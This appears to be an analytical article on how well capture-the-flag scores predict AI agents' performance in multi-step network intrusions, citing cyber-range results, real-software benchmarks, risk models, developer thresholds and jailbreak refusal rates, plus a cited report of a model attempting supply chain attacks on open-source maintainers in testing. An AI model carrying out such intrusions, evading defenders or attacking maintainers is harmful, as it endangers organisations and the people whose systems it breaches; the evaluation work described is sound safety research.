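The whole difference can't be attributed to the number of targets, because the tasks, tools and budgets also differed, and the main results include no runs on the same 40 challenges one at a time. The scaffold left the models little choice of targets, since it queued every service it found and gave each the same budget. Four of the six models worked through all 40 services, so they mostly failed at exploiting targets rather than at picking them.

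Rani and colleagues also built two challenges in which the agent had to break into a public website and use it to reach a second service hidden behind it. Of the five flags in these challenges, the best two models found two and the other four found one.

### Working through a long chain

Suppose an attack has n steps, each succeeds with probability p independently of the others, and a single failure ends the attack. The whole attack then succeeds with probability

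pⁿ

An agent that is 95% reliable at each step would complete a 32-step attack only 19% of the time. If it can notice when a step fails and retry it once, its reliability per step rises to 99.75%, and it completes the attack 92% of the time. Recovering from mistakes can therefore matter more than small gains in skill. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* similarly describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or repair their own errors.

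AISI tests this with cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker must chain many steps to reach a goal. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network that the agent can access from the start. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse-engineering software.

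| Model | Token limit | Average steps completed | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

The first two rows come from AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which found that progress rose steadily with the logarithm of the token budget. For Opus 4.6, each doubling of the budget added a little under two steps.

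Step counts can make an agent look closer to finishing than it is. The best run in the paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but a human expert would need only about 6 hours for those steps and 14 for the whole attack. By this estimate, the remaining steps would take an expert about three times as long, on average, as the completed ones. The 14-hour figure is uncertain, since AISI put the total at 20 hours when it reported the Mythos Preview result.

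AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI reports that a newer version of the model solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) discusses a joint British and American test on the 32-step network, published in July 2026, and concludes that open-weight models can now carry out a complete intrusion into a weakly defended network, which only a few closed models could do before.

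### A network with no planted route

AISI deliberately left a weak route for the agent to find in its early ranges, but left none in Zero Energy, a range that simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design.

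AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the results on 1 December.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared this time with the five months that people had spent on the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that those people were building the range, not trying to complete it.

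Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that the model can do this reliably, although a model with a true success rate of about 78% would still produce this result one time in 20. AISI also noted that both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. An agent that can work this way depends less on a published attack that fits the target.

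AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for this test, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. The network had automated security controls but no team that watched for intruders and responded. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the agents had fewer ways in but also less to search.

AISI also made a mistake in the set-up that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no login details, but they effectively began with a foothold inside the network. The test therefore shows that they could take over the network from within, but not whether they could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

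### Defenders

Of the four difficulties, published tests cover active defence least. AISI's early ranges did not penalise actions that would set off security alerts, so an agent could keep trying different actions without having to avoid detection. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the NCSC observed in March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

By the same arithmetic as above, an intruder with a 5% chance of alerting the defenders at each of 32 steps would finish undetected only 19% of the time. The intruder can retry a failed step but can't undo an alert. A median run of 15 hours, like GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy, would also give a security team time to react.

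The best direct evidence comes from Irregular, whose atomic challenges include a group on evasion, or avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on these and the older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51%, although Astra did far better on most of Irregular's other tests. Models may therefore be improving much faster at breaking in than at staying hidden, but this evidence covers only one small set of tasks and two models from the same company.

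Alias Robotics, which makes the CAI agent and promotes automated defence, tested AI attackers against an automated defender that closed network ports and changed the rules during the attack. Its paper *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%. The wide range suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the network.

### Real software

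CVE-Bench, CyberGym and BountyBench, all from 2025, use flaws from real software instead of flaws that a puzzle author invented. CVE-Bench asks agents to exploit published flaws in web applications, and CyberGym asks them to trigger known flaws in open-source projects. BountyBench asks them to detect, exploit or patch 40 flaws for which companies offered rewards.

Early BountyBench scores were far below those on CTF tasks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench but only 5% of BountyBench, where the best agent at the time reached 12.5%. These scores are too old to indicate what current models can do, but they show that a CTF score could not be assumed to hold for real code.

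A newer result suggests that the age of the vulnerabilities also matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym and 100% on ExploitBench, but its ExploitBench score fell to 39% when OpenAI rebuilt that benchmark with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model's training data may have included information about the older vulnerabilities, or the new ones may be harder to exploit.

These benchmarks all still guarantee that a flaw exists, but Irregular's FrontierCyber gives the agent a goal on current, off-the-shelf software or hardware with no planted weakness. Irregular may not know in advance whether the goal is achievable.

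| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty predictions were poor. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. A puzzle's author knows the steps to the flag and can judge how long they are, but nobody can judge this for a flaw that has not yet been found.

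Astra's successes included finding flaws that nobody had reported. One, in a widely used open-source database system, would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another was in the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a full attack would have needed a second flaw. Irregular is disclosing the flaws to the parties responsible.

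Models can also find chains of weaknesses that people have overlooked. In a cloud set-up, one model used less than £150 of tokens to find a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data. AISI says its engineers could follow the route but that a routine review would probably have missed it.

### Whether the same models come out on top

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra rank in the same order on CTFs and realistic tests, which is the minimum to expect if CTF scores predict performance on those tests.

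| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's atomic challenges: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Irregular's atomic challenges: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Irregular's atomic challenges: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench (long scenarios) | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber (real systems) | 15% | 38% |
| Zero Energy | None | All 11 completed runs |

The short tasks correctly rank Astra above Sol, but they give little idea of how much stronger Astra is, partly because Sol had nearly saturated them. Sol was only six points behind on the network attack tasks, and someone who saw only that result might have expected it to do nearly as well as Astra on a whole network. Sol failed Zero Energy every time, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

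The pattern was similar in spring 2026. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* describes Mythos Preview as broadly level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's apprentice-level tasks, but of the three, only Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones. Expert-level tasks separated the models better. According to gentic.news, GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% on them, well below GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, the two models that finished The Last Ones.

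Small differences in results on the ranges, however, are weak evidence that one model is better than another. Reports differ on whether GPT-5.5 succeeded in two or three of ten attempts at The Last Ones, while the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six. Two equally good models, each with a 45% chance of success per attempt, would differ by three or more successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time.

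Model rankings on short tasks and long attacks agree less well when open models are compared with closed ones. In AISI's tests, for example, DeepSeek V4-Pro fell further behind the closed models on a simulated company network than on narrow tasks. A developer can improve a model on short tasks without making it equally good at long ones, so CTF scores are a better guide to how models perform in long attacks when the models come from similar developers.

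### From solved tasks to estimated losses

Policymakers need to know how much harm a model could do, which no benchmark measures directly. Murray and colleagues tried to bridge the gap with models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model estimates the expected yearly loss as

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product. The researchers divide an attack into the stages of the ATT&CK catalogue, such as gaining access or moving through the network, and assume that the attacker has to succeed at every stage that the scenario includes:

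P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

Here P(s₂ | s₁) is the chance of succeeding at stage 2 after succeeding at stage 1. The researchers ranked the Cybench tasks by first-solve time, picked five, and asked experts to imagine an attacker whose AI could solve every task up to a given one. The experts then estimated that attacker's chance of success at each stage. The researchers used Cybench mainly for stages that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for exploiting flaws in working systems.

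Multiplying the probabilities for each stage makes the result very sensitive to these estimates. Suppose an attack has five stages and an unaided attacker has a 60% chance at each, or 7.8% overall. If AI raises each chance to 80%, the attack succeeds 33% of the time, about a fourfold increase. If AI raises each chance only to 70%, the attack succeeds 17% of the time, about a twofold increase.

Nine experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The other scenarios required too many estimates for them to cover, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. For the scenario that both covered, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The total increases in risk could differ more than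 tenfold.

In the models, AI at its October 2025 capability level raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks raised it further. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They attribute the fall in estimated risk in the other two scenarios partly to the language model's ranges, which were narrower than those of the starting figures.

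The method does make explicit how it estimates harm from solved puzzles, so critics can dispute a particular number. But some of its estimates depend on Cybench. Murray and colleagues wanted benchmarks that models had not yet saturated, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 100% on Cybench within months. Any stronger model now gets the same estimate for the stages tied to that benchmark, even if it can take over a network that Opus 4.6 could not.

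### Developers' thresholds

AI developers usually define a level of capability in advance and tighten their safeguards when a model reaches it. A CTF score can't show that a model has reached OpenAI's Critical level, which concerns attacks on well-protected real systems. Easy puzzles can still work as a first filter, because a model that fails them with a large budget and no refusals is very unlikely to be Critical. Models that solve them all need harder tests.

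OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, mentions the model's perfect ExploitBench score and the previously unknown flaws it found and could exploit in browsers and operating systems. The flaws are much stronger evidence for the rating than the score, because they directly meet part of the definition of Critical.

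AISI says that Zero Energy supports the rating, because the Astra models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target. Irregular was more cautious, finding that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible because AISI's target was a small network without defenders, while Irregular's hardest challenges use real products. Together, they place the model's ability somewhere between what it takes to attack a weakly defended company and what it takes to attack the best-protected systems, which is a wide range for a decision about release.

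A threshold concerns what a model can do, but the risk also depends on who can get the model to do it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI limited a version of Astra that refuses fewer requests to approved security professionals, and it continues to monitor Astra's use.

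### What real attackers have done with AI

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

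CTF tasks, like current attacks, mostly rely on familiar weaknesses, so they are more relevant to those attacks than their artificiality suggests. Planted flaws such as injection and forgotten directories resemble the exposed page with a default password at a Wiz customer, a page that a human intruder had found first.

Much of what a puzzle leaves out also matters less to an attacker who doesn't care which company gets hit. Such an attacker can abandon any target that takes too long or has a flaw the agent can't find, and an alert at one company doesn't necessarily stop the attack on the next. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average, or $40 at $2 an attempt and a 5% success rate. An attacker who wants one particular, well-defended organisation can't switch targets, so Zero Energy and the evasion tests are much better guides to that threat than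 any CTF score.

Reports of real attacks are also biased, because they cover only attacks that somebody noticed and linked to AI. Noisy agents that repeat familiar techniques are the easiest to catch. A careful group that used a model to find an unknown flaw and then broke in quietly might not appear in the NCSC's figures.
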